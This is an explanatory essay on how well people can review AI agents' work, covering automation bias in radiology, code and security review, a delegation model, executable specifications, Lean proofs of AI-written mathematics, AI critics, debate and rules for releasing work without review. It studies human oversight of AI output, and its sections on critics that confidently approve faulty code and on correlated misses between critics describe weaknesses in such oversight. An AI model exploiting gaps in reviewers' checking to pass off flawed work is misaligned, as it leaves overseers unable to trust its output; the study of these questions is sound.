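Knowing the business helped less than one might expect. Most participants didn't object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, even though marketing staff think about holidays all the time. No one questioned why the AI looked for the best advertising budget only among amounts the company had already spent. Virk and Liu think people struggle to use what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. Participants were also better at noticing wrong steps than missing ones.

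Some complaints were mistaken. One participant wanted the AI to use more data for testing its model than for training it, which would usually leave too little to train on. An employer who relies on novice reviewers therefore has to pay someone to check which objections are valid.

In a follow-up with 18 new participants, the researchers broke the explanations into clearly marked steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the single-price analysis in this form caught the error. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine did, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. On some other tasks, the alternatives seemed to help. With groups this small, a few unusually careful people could have produced either result.

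The experiment had no experts for comparison, so it can't show how much better a data scientist would have done. It also used an older model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and the researchers corrected the model's explanations by hand. Real users may get explanations that don't match the code, which would make reviewing harder. The experiment does show that a warning and a small reward aren't enough to make intelligent novices reliable reviewers.

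### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

Medicine offers a cleaner comparison between levels of experience, because researchers can give everyone the same images and control what the AI suggests. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system also suggested a category for each. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

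| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, the three groups did almost equally well. When it was wrong, the very experienced group gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced group, but still got over half of their ratings wrong. The very experienced group averaged over 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. In it, Dratsch says he was surprised that even such experienced readers did so much worse when the AI was wrong.

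These numbers probably don't carry over directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated. Researchers chose its suggestions in advance, and it was wrong on 30% of the main set. Radiologists who used a real system that failed that often might learn to distrust it, but a more accurate system would give them longer runs of good advice and more reason to relax. The very experienced group also had only five people.

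Other imaging studies suggest that the benefit of experience depends on the kind of error. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans. In some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers had some suspicion about 37% of these cases without AI and 77% with the false marks. The share rose from 40% to 53% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 37% for very experienced readers.

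It is harder for an expert to correct an AI that overlooks a cancer than one that marks healthy tissue, because no mark shows the expert where to look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press, describes an experiment in which readers typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly called the images clear. Eye tracking showed that in those cases they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. So at least some of them may never have examined the tumour properly, rather than examining it and deferring to the AI.

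### Experience and security bugs

Years of experience don't reliably make someone a better reviewer of software either. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security holes in a small web application. It contained seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. People wrote the application, so trust in AI can't explain the result.

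The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. This suggests that reviewers differed partly in how willing they were to report a problem. An employer who rewards reviewers for the number of faults they find could get more false alarms instead of better judgment.

Years spent writing websites may teach a developer little about how attackers break into them, so the finding doesn't show that skill is useless in security review. Comparing security specialists with ordinary developers might have produced a different result. Ma and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking about each relevant skill instead of counting years in the job, but they still relied on people's judgments of their own skills.

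### Why experts miss errors they could recognise

Experts may miss faults that they know how to recognize. In an online experiment that Çalikli and Bacchelli helped run, 150 participants, most with at least three years of experience as professional developers, reviewed code that contained a vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find it. Adding a security checklist didn't significantly improve the results further, even when it was tailored to the code. One sentence of instructions can't teach someone security, so many of the reviewers must already have had the knowledge and not thought to use it.

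Reviewers have an extra reason not to check an agent's work thoroughly, because the agent has already given an answer and checking it can feel like doing the work twice. Telling reviewers that the AI is unreliable doesn't seem to eliminate automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, cites evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

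In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis adds a reason specific to programming. Programmers have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it themselves, but they can approve an agent's change without understanding it, and if the automated tests pass, nothing reveals that they didn't understand it. He also argues that language models write code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, while human mistakes are often easier for another person to spot. He offers no measurements, but the experts in Ma and colleagues' study who couldn't explain their own models fit his account well.

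The problem is worse when errors are rare, because reviewers who seldom find one get little practice and have less reason to look. Most experiments include far more errors than a good agent would make, so they may overstate how well reviewers would do in ordinary work, when nobody has told them there are errors to find.

Time pressure and habit also affect how closely experts check AI work. One expert data scientist in Ma and colleagues' study said he didn't "verify thousands of lines of code" and was working the way he usually did. Another said that he and his colleagues now looked only at summaries in their daily work. Both had the skills to check more closely, and a thorough check might have caught the leak. But it would have taken time that they could spend on other tasks, and their employer might never have found out whether they did it.

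### How better checking skill can lead to worse work

Even a rational reviewer may check too little if careful checking takes up their time and mostly benefits their employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. A worker who delegates chooses how much effort to spend on checking, and redoes the task by hand if they find an error.

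Let *p*ᴀ be the chance that the AI does the task correctly and *p*ᴡ the chance that the worker does. If the worker detects a share φ of the AI's errors, the chance that a delegated task ends up correct is

*p*ᴀ + (1 − *p*ᴀ) × φ × *p*ᴡ.

The second part covers tasks that the AI gets wrong, the worker catches and the worker then does correctly. In the paper's main example, the detection rate is

φ = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*),

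where α is the worker's checking skill and *s*, between 0 and 1, is the effort spent on checking. More effort always catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort helps less than the last.

The paper uses illustrative numbers to show what can go wrong. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 units from a correct result, loses 6 from a wrong one, and bears the full cost of their own effort. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. For a worker whose cost of doing the task by hand is 1.2 units, working out the best choice at three levels of checking skill gives the following results.

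| Checking skill (α) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's best choice | Do it by hand | Delegate and check | Delegate and check |
| AI errors caught | – | 26% | 61% |
| Tasks done correctly | 75% | 72% | 81% |
| Worker's payoff | 3.30 | 3.32 | 4.30 |
| Employer's payoff | 7.14 | 6.45 | 8.74 |

The workers in the first two columns have almost the same skill. For the slightly better checker, delegating is just worthwhile because the effort saved outweighs a few more failures. That worker gains 0.02 units by delegating, while the employer loses about 0.7, or 10%. In this example, the employer benefits from delegation only once the worker's skill reaches nearly 0.4. Workers with skill between 0.27 and that level want to delegate even though their employer would be better off if they didn't.

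The sudden change is in whether the worker delegates. Each additional task delegated brings the same expected gain or loss, so it is best to delegate either everything or nothing. Among workers who delegate, the share of errors caught rises gradually with skill. In one of the paper's extensions, each additional task delegated burdens the worker more than the last. The change is then smoother, but some workers still delegate too much.

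A better AI system can also make the results worse. Suppose the same worker can't check the AI's output at all. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, the payoff from delegating is 3.1, so the worker does the task by hand and gets 75% of tasks right. If the AI improves to 70%, the payoff from delegating rises to 3.8, so the worker delegates everything and the share of correct results falls to 70%. This can happen only while the AI is less accurate than the worker, so it is no reason to avoid a system that is already more accurate than its users.

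All of this can happen even when workers are neither lazy nor biased. Huang and colleagues assume that workers know how accurate the AI is and how well they can check it. When workers overrate the AI, more of them delegate too much. The novices in Ma and colleagues' study also overrated how closely they would supervise the agent, so real workers may do worse than the rational workers Huang and colleagues assume.

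Little direct evidence supports the model so far. Huang and colleagues work through data from one clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on every listed condition in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 when working with AI, while the AI alone did so in 14. Working with AI took about a third less time. The model predicts this pattern for someone who delegates too much, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the researchers present the example only as an illustration. The model is mainly useful for showing why hiring experts may not be enough, since an employer also has to make careful checking worth their time.

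### What juniors can review

Many juniors are novices at the work they would review, but some aren't. The junior data scientist who spotted the leak had worked in the role for at least five years. His success is a reason to choose reviewers by their skill at the task instead of their job grade, but it doesn't suggest that a new graduate would have spotted the leak too.

Novices can usefully look for errors that show up when they compare the AI's explanation with the original request. The AI that tested one price when it should have tested a range made this kind of mistake. Half of the business users caught it when the explanation was an ordinary paragraph, and nearly all did when the steps were set out clearly. Finding one such error is useful even if the novice misses five others, as long as someone more skilled still decides whether to accept the work.

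Juniors might also be good at comparing text with numbers, which even the experts neglected. An employer could ask a junior to find the figure behind every claim in a report and mark any claim that doesn't match. This takes patience and some basic knowledge, and the security experiment suggests that people find more when they know what to look for. But nobody in these experiments tried it with juniors. The security checklist also didn't add anything, which is a reason not to expect too much from a longer list of instructions.

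Novices do much worse with errors that require them to question the method or notice what is missing. No novice recognised label leakage, and most of the business users overlooked holidays even though they knew the business. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating only a fifth of the time when the AI suggested a wrong one. If novices like these had the final say, they would approve much of the faulty work.

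For this kind of work, the reviewer needs to be an expert who has enough time and a reason to look closely. A junior can review the work first and may catch some of the simpler mistakes. But the expert shouldn't treat a clean report from the junior as evidence that the method is sound, or there will in effect be no expert review.

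## Can tools lower the skill a reviewer needs?

Tools can help a less skilled reviewer catch faults that otherwise only an expert would find. But most tools still need an expert to write the tests, confirm what a formal proof has proved, or tell an AI critic's good objections from its bad ones. A tool that cuts an expert's reading from a day to an hour is still very useful when agents produce more than anyone can read.

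### Tests and written specifications

An executable specification is a set of tests in nearly ordinary language, so that people who don't program can read and correct them.

Suppose an agent writes a program that calculates how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. International rules require enough for 30 minutes in a jet and 45 minutes in a piston aircraft, but the agent swaps the two numbers. Someone who knows flight planning has written this test: "Given a jet, when the program calculates the final reserve, then the reserve lasts 30 minutes." The computer runs the test, gets 45 minutes and reports a failure. A reviewer who sees the failure can send the code back without knowing anything about aviation, but the person who wrote the test had to know the rule and think to check it.

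The fuel bug comes from small experiments in which Zietsman (2026) compared executable specifications with AI critics, systems that read a piece of work and list possible faults. Each experiment used five short functions with one planted bug apiece, and every critic reviewed each function five times without seeing the specification. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap-year rule wrong, Claude found all of them every time.

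Zietsman then tried bugs that count as errors only under the conventions of a particular field. At first the functions came with descriptions that stated the convention, so the critic could compare the code with the description. After Zietsman replaced these with neutral descriptions, Claude still found three of the five bugs every time and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the last, a method of estimating interest rates that looks reasonable but isn't the one bond markets use. A third experiment tested four critics on new bugs.

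| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps reserve fuel for jets and piston aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Misplaces the boundary of the gas industry's trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Accepts the cause of an injury as the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Weights the digits of a ship's number in the wrong order | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
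| Miscalculates an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The specifications caught every bug in all three experiments, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. The result shows that a specification can catch a bug once somebody has thought of the right rule, but it doesn't show how often real specifications include that rule. Fifteen planted bugs are also too few to estimate how often critics miss bugs like these.

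In all five of its reviews of the fuel function, Claude stated the swapped numbers as the official rule and declared the code correct. Those reviews would have given a novice more reason to trust the faulty code. The accident with the descriptions is more encouraging, because it suggests that an expert who can't program could help a critic a great deal by writing one sentence about how the field does things.

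### Machine-checked proofs

A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test. Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, but this can be too much even for experts. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. According to the Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees spent years on the proof but could not certify all of it.

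A proof assistant is a program that does this checking. Lean is the one most often used for AI-written mathematics. A person or an AI system first translates the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument into Lean's language. Lean then checks that each step follows from earlier steps, the definitions or accepted axioms. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, so the reviewer also looks for that word. Quartz (2026) reported that it appeared in none of the ten proofs OpenAI released in August 2026.

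The reviewer can now accept without reading the argument that the theorem follows, but still has to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one people care about. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such prime exists and so there are no exceptions. Most people can spot the problem in that example, but when the conditions come from a specialised part of geometry, it may take a geometer to notice that nothing satisfies them, or that a definition leaves out the difficult cases.

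OpenAI gave mathematicians a lot of this work on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Readers had to check the rest in the usual way.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will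 contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

In February 2026, OpenAI published attempted proofs for ten research problems. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. One attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

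Even when a Lean proof is complete, specialists may still need to check that it matches the argument in the paper. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that four weeks later a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's. The claimed result may well survive, but anyone who studied the paper's method because they thought Lean had checked it was mistaken.

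Lean also can't check whether a result is new, interesting or useful. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A correct proof that nobody can understand settles its question but gives other mathematicians little to build on.

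With a proof assistant such as Lean, a reviewer needs almost no skill to check that the conclusion follows, which is otherwise a very demanding part of review. Specialists still have to do the rest. Few other jobs can use a proof assistant as fully, because few have requirements precise enough to translate into Lean.

### AI critics

An AI critic needs no formal statement, so people can use it on almost anything. The critic reads the work and lists possible problems, and the reviewer decides which are real and which matter. In the employee-departure task, a good critic would point out the label leakage, and a novice could then confirm it by comparing two pieces of code. But the critic might also list the sample size, a missing legend and an outdated software library, and the novice would have to realise that only the leak makes the model useless. Critics can also miss a serious problem. Two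 of the novices in Ma and colleagues' study had agents criticise their work and still didn't learn about the leak.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. It caught more bugs than the people paid to review the same code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone did and reported fewer false ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out its false reports.

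Newer critics can read whole scientific papers, and researchers have tested them by planting errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The models found nearly all of his first set of errors, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting important sentences. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

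All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, and a statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing information, but no system did. People in the experiments described earlier also had trouble noticing omissions, so a critic may be least helpful with the errors that reviewers most need help finding.

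Litvak did not measure false alarms, but his figures show how much a critic can give a reviewer to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, of which about seven matched planted errors. Some of the other 44 may identify real flaws in the original paper, while others may be trivial or wrong. The comments cost about 30 cents per paper, but sorting them could take an expert hours.

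Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and also gave the AI critics clean copies. They built one of the critics, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, looks up cited papers and checks calculations with software. The table gives the share of planted errors that some of the critics caught in the astrophysics papers.

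| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 9% | 42% | 19% | 44% | 29% |

The last two rows use the same model with the same tools. When the researchers asked for a referee report in one sentence, the agent read the paper and replied. When they gave it detailed instructions on what to check and how, it also wrote and ran 21 scripts to test the papers' calculations, and it caught twice as many errors. A novice would probably type a request like the first one. But an expert can write the detailed instructions once and share them with everyone, so in this case a tool can pass some skill from experts to novices.

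For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about clean papers were clearly false. (This is a share of complaints, not of sound papers, so it is not the false alarm rate used earlier.) Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A reviewer who can't follow the mathematics would have no good way to tell which of these complaints to ignore.

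These figures are somewhat uncertain because AI models did most of the judging, and the researchers compared the models' verdicts with a person's on only one paper. The benchmark also leaves out questions such as whether a study needed another control group or whether its result matters. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded these questions because they are hard to score, which also makes them hard to delegate to a critic.

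### What experts think of the critics

A larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), asked 45 specialist scientists to rate criticisms of 82 papers published in *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models, which could read each paper's manuscript, supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

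On average, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48% for the human reviewer the scientists rated best on each paper. The other two models did about as well as that best human. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have raised their scores by leaving out weaker points. About a quarter of the models' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

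The models were especially good at tedious work. They read submitted code and found bugs, leaked data and places where the code didn't match the paper. One scientist admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long. The experts in Ma and colleagues' study did badly at this kind of comparison, so a critic could make up for a weakness that experience alone doesn't seem to fix.

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewers, though. About 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92% of the humans'. A patient novice could easily find some of the mistakes by checking the paper under review. One of Claude Opus 4.5's criticisms was that an air-pollution paper had not corrected a known bias, but the paper described the correction in an equation and several lines of text.

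Spotting other mistakes required knowledge of the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper from CERN for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but CERN keeps them internally and nobody in the field expects a paper to include them. A novice who checked the complaint against the paper would find it true and might hold up the paper for no reason. Overlooking conventions like this was the weakness the scientists mentioned most often.

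When two of the scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on its significance only 60% of the time. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 109 sets of reviews, or more than four hours per set. They were grading every comment for research, which takes longer than deciding what to do about each comment, but experts clearly still have work to do when they use a critic.

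### Correlated errors

Using several critics sounds like an easy way to catch what one misses, and it works best when they miss different things. Suppose two critics each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 9%. If they always miss the same faults, the second critic adds nothing and both will miss 30%. In general, for critics that miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the faults, the share that both miss is

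*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0.5, the two critics in the example would both miss about 20%.

Litvak's results fall between the extremes. Combining systems cut missed errors from 29 to 7, but if the 11 systems had missed errors independently, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped them all. Running the same model three times found nothing new. Kim and colleagues also found much more overlap between two AI models' criticisms than between two human reviewers'. When they compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, about 21% of the pairs matched for two models and 3% for two people.

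The problem is more serious when the critic makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks, as it may when both run on the same model. Zietsman planted the fuel bug, but a Claude agent could have written it unprompted if its model had the numbers swapped, and a Claude critic would then have confirmed it. Planted errors may therefore make critics look better than they are. A person chooses which errors to plant, whereas an agent's real errors are concentrated in the gaps in its knowledge, which a similar critic is more likely to share.

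Critics from different companies are more independent. Gemini found the fuel bug that three other critics missed. But none of the four applied the rule about diagnosis codes, even though it is in published coding guidelines. Critics would presumably do worse on rules that exist only inside one firm. Even a dozen critics can't apply a firm's rule on overtime during sick leave unless somebody gives it to them.

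### Debate before a human judge

A critic's false alarms are a problem for novices because nobody rebuts them. In a debate, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides who is right. Leike's argument that evaluating work is easier than producing it gives some reason to hope that debate could work.

In a debate over the employee-departure model, one debater says the prototype is ready to use, and the other says its 90% accuracy is meaningless because of label leakage. The first replies that the agent removed the "burnout score" before training. The second points to the line of code where after-hours work, which is part of that score, is still an input. The judge only has to look at that line and follow an explanation of why it matters, rather than search the whole notebook or know in advance what leakage is. If the second debater had invented the problem, the first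 could have shown that the line didn't exist.

In the best-known test with human judges, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave judges questions about a story they couldn't read, which stood in for lacking expertise. Two AI debaters with access to the text argued for different answers and could quote from it, and the software marked the genuine quotations. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

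In a later trial that used real disagreements, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Those who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than those who consulted a single adviser. This result compares two kinds of AI help, so it doesn't measure how much better debate is than no help.

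These results are promising, but neither experiment asked a novice to decide whether an agent's program or analysis was fit to use. A judge without access to a story can still understand a quotation from it, but one who has never studied statistics may not understand the decisive point even when a debater explains it, and has no software to mark which explanations are sound. Each trial also gave the judges a question that somebody already knew how to answer, whereas in real review the hard part is often thinking of the question. If neither debater knows the rule about diagnosis codes, for example, the debate won't cover it.

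### Releasing some work without review

An employer could also save its experts' time by having them review only the outputs that most need it, but those are hard to identify. In a common arrangement, one AI system produces an answer, a second scores it, and the first tries again if the score is too low. But a high score doesn't prove that an answer is good, and each extra attempt gives the first system another chance to produce a bad answer that passes.

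Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, offer a way to choose the passing score using experts' judgments:

1. The employer decides what share of released answers may be wrong, say 5%, and how confident it wants to be of staying below that, say 95%.
2. The AI systems work through a set of trial tasks, using passing scores picked at random from a list.
3. Experts judge the answers that pass, since only those would go out without review.
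4. A statistical test rejects any combination of passing score and number of attempts that hasn't shown that it meets the limit.
5. The employer uses whichever remaining combination releases the most answers, and experts handle all the other tasks.

The fourth step tests whether a rule produces errors in fewer than 5% of released answers. If the rate were 5%, the chance that experts would find no errors in *n* answers would be 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so 59 correct answers in a row are enough to approve one rule. If the experts find one error, they need to judge 93 answers in total and find no others. Testing many rules at once requires stronger evidence, because one of them might pass by luck.

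Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports. As they collected more expert judgments, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to about 24%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. Skipping review for about a quarter of answers is useful, but people still had to handle the rest.

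The method also depends on how good the experts are. It counts any answer they accept as correct, so if they notice only half of the wrong answers, a measured error rate of 4% is really 8%. The error limit is an average, so an employer could meet it while getting every question about one unusual kind of lease wrong. The guarantee applies only while the AI systems and the mix of tasks stay as they were during the trial, so an employer that switches to a newer model needs another round of judgments from its experts.

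## Does handing work to AI weaken the skills that review depends on?

Most tools for checking agents' work still need an expert, and those experts mostly learned by doing the work themselves. If agents now do that work, juniors may never learn to judge it and seniors may forget how. The evidence is better for the worry about juniors.

### How people learn to judge work

People learn to judge work partly by making mistakes in their own. A programmer who has spent an evening finding out why a program froze will look for the same cause in other people's code. But people need feedback to learn from practice, and a forecaster who never finds out whether it rained could forecast for decades without getting much better.

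Novices also learn by watching experts decide what to ignore. If an automated check of a large program prints 40 warnings and only one matters, a junior engineer can watch a senior engineer skip the other 39 and learn something that probably isn't in any manual. The AI critic that faulted the CERN paper lacked this kind of knowledge.

Agents can take away some of these chances to learn. A junior who asks an agent for code may get a working version and never run into the error that would have taught them something. A senior who gives the task to an agent doesn't explain it to a junior.

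The loss may also be hard to see. Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does a task now with whatever help they have, from learning, what they can still do later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use capture how people apply skills much better than how they acquire them. A finished task looks the same in a company's records whether or not the junior who submitted it understood it.

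### Can people learn by reviewing?

Juniors who review agents' work instead of doing the work themselves might learn from the reviewing. Students often learn well from worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out. In Große and Renkl's (2007) experiments with probability problems, a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions helped learners who already knew a fair amount, but those who knew little did better with correct solutions only.

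An agent's work is harder to learn from than a textbook's faulty example, because nobody knows in advance where the mistakes are. No novice in Ma and colleagues' study recognised the label leakage. Unless somebody explained it to them afterwards, the main lesson they could have drawn from the model's score was the mistaken one that 90% accuracy means a good model.

Code review has long helped to train programmers, because the comments go to the person who wrote the code. When a senior programmer asks why a program retries a payment forever, the junior who wrote it has to think about the answer. If an agent wrote the code, the junior can paste the question into the agent and send back a new version without understanding the question or the new code. Talking to juniors about the code might prevent this. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a finding by Kannam and colleagues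 that students learned from interviews about their own code.

Some teachers are trying to make review a separate exercise. *AgentForge* (2026) describes a platform on which 37 software-engineering students could act as the code reviewer, planner, author or tester in a team of agents. They read the description of a fault and the work handed to them, submitted a response, and watched what the agents did next. They could also ask an AI coach for help. Because all the students used the same platform, the exercise can't show whether reviewing taught them as much as writing the code would have.

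Juniors can probably learn from reviewing if they already know the basics and someone tells them what they missed. It is unknown whether that could replace several years of doing the work.

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

The best direct evidence on novices is a randomised trial that Shen and Tamkin ran as part of a research fellowship at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can run other tasks while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a website.

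Shen and Tamkin gave participants up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks and told them to work as fast as they could. The first task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run, and the second was to fetch a set of records and handle missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. All participants then took a quiz on the Trio library without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, asked them to find errors in code, explain what code does and show that they understood the library's concepts.

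The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. This is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time.

AI didn't save a significant amount of time either, mainly because some people spent so long talking to it. At least one participant spent 11 minutes of the session on questions. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

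The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median number of errors was three without AI and one with it. In Trio, for example, a program has to pass the library a function to run later. Beginners sometimes call the function themselves and pass the result, and Python stops with an error. Someone who has made this mistake knows what it looks like, but someone whose assistant always wrote the line correctly might not notice it.

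That explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned to compare question types, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

More than half of the trial's participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary describes them as mostly junior. All were new to Trio. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, which suggests that using AI can reduce how much seniors learn about something new, as it can for juniors.

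### Which uses of AI got in the way of learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
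| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These 24 people averaged about 51%, which would put the group without AI at roughly two-thirds. The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, so they seem to have learned about as much as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%.

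People who kept asking the assistant to find or fix their mistakes took the longest and learned the least. This matters for review because it is easy to supervise an agent the same way, by running the program, pasting in the error, and asking the agent to try again.

People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it, so learning probably depends on thinking, not on time spent at the keyboard. Some AI users knew they had missed something. One said they had been "lazy", and AI users as a group rated their own learning lower than the other participants did.

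The table can't show that asking for explanations improves learning. People chose how to use the assistant, and the curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The 86% in the top row comes from only two people, so it means very little.

Agents might make the problem worse, since they do more of the work and ask for less input than a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect this but did not test it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a study that fits their prediction, in which students using coding agents got further with their tasks at first but understood the code less well.

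The trial lasted about an hour, and participants got $150 whether or not they learned anything. Programmers who will need a library for years have more reason to learn it, and can learn what they missed later. But an employer can't assume that people told to learn without AI will do so. In an early pilot, 35% of the people meant to work without AI used it anyway. Even after a stricter warning, about a quarter did.

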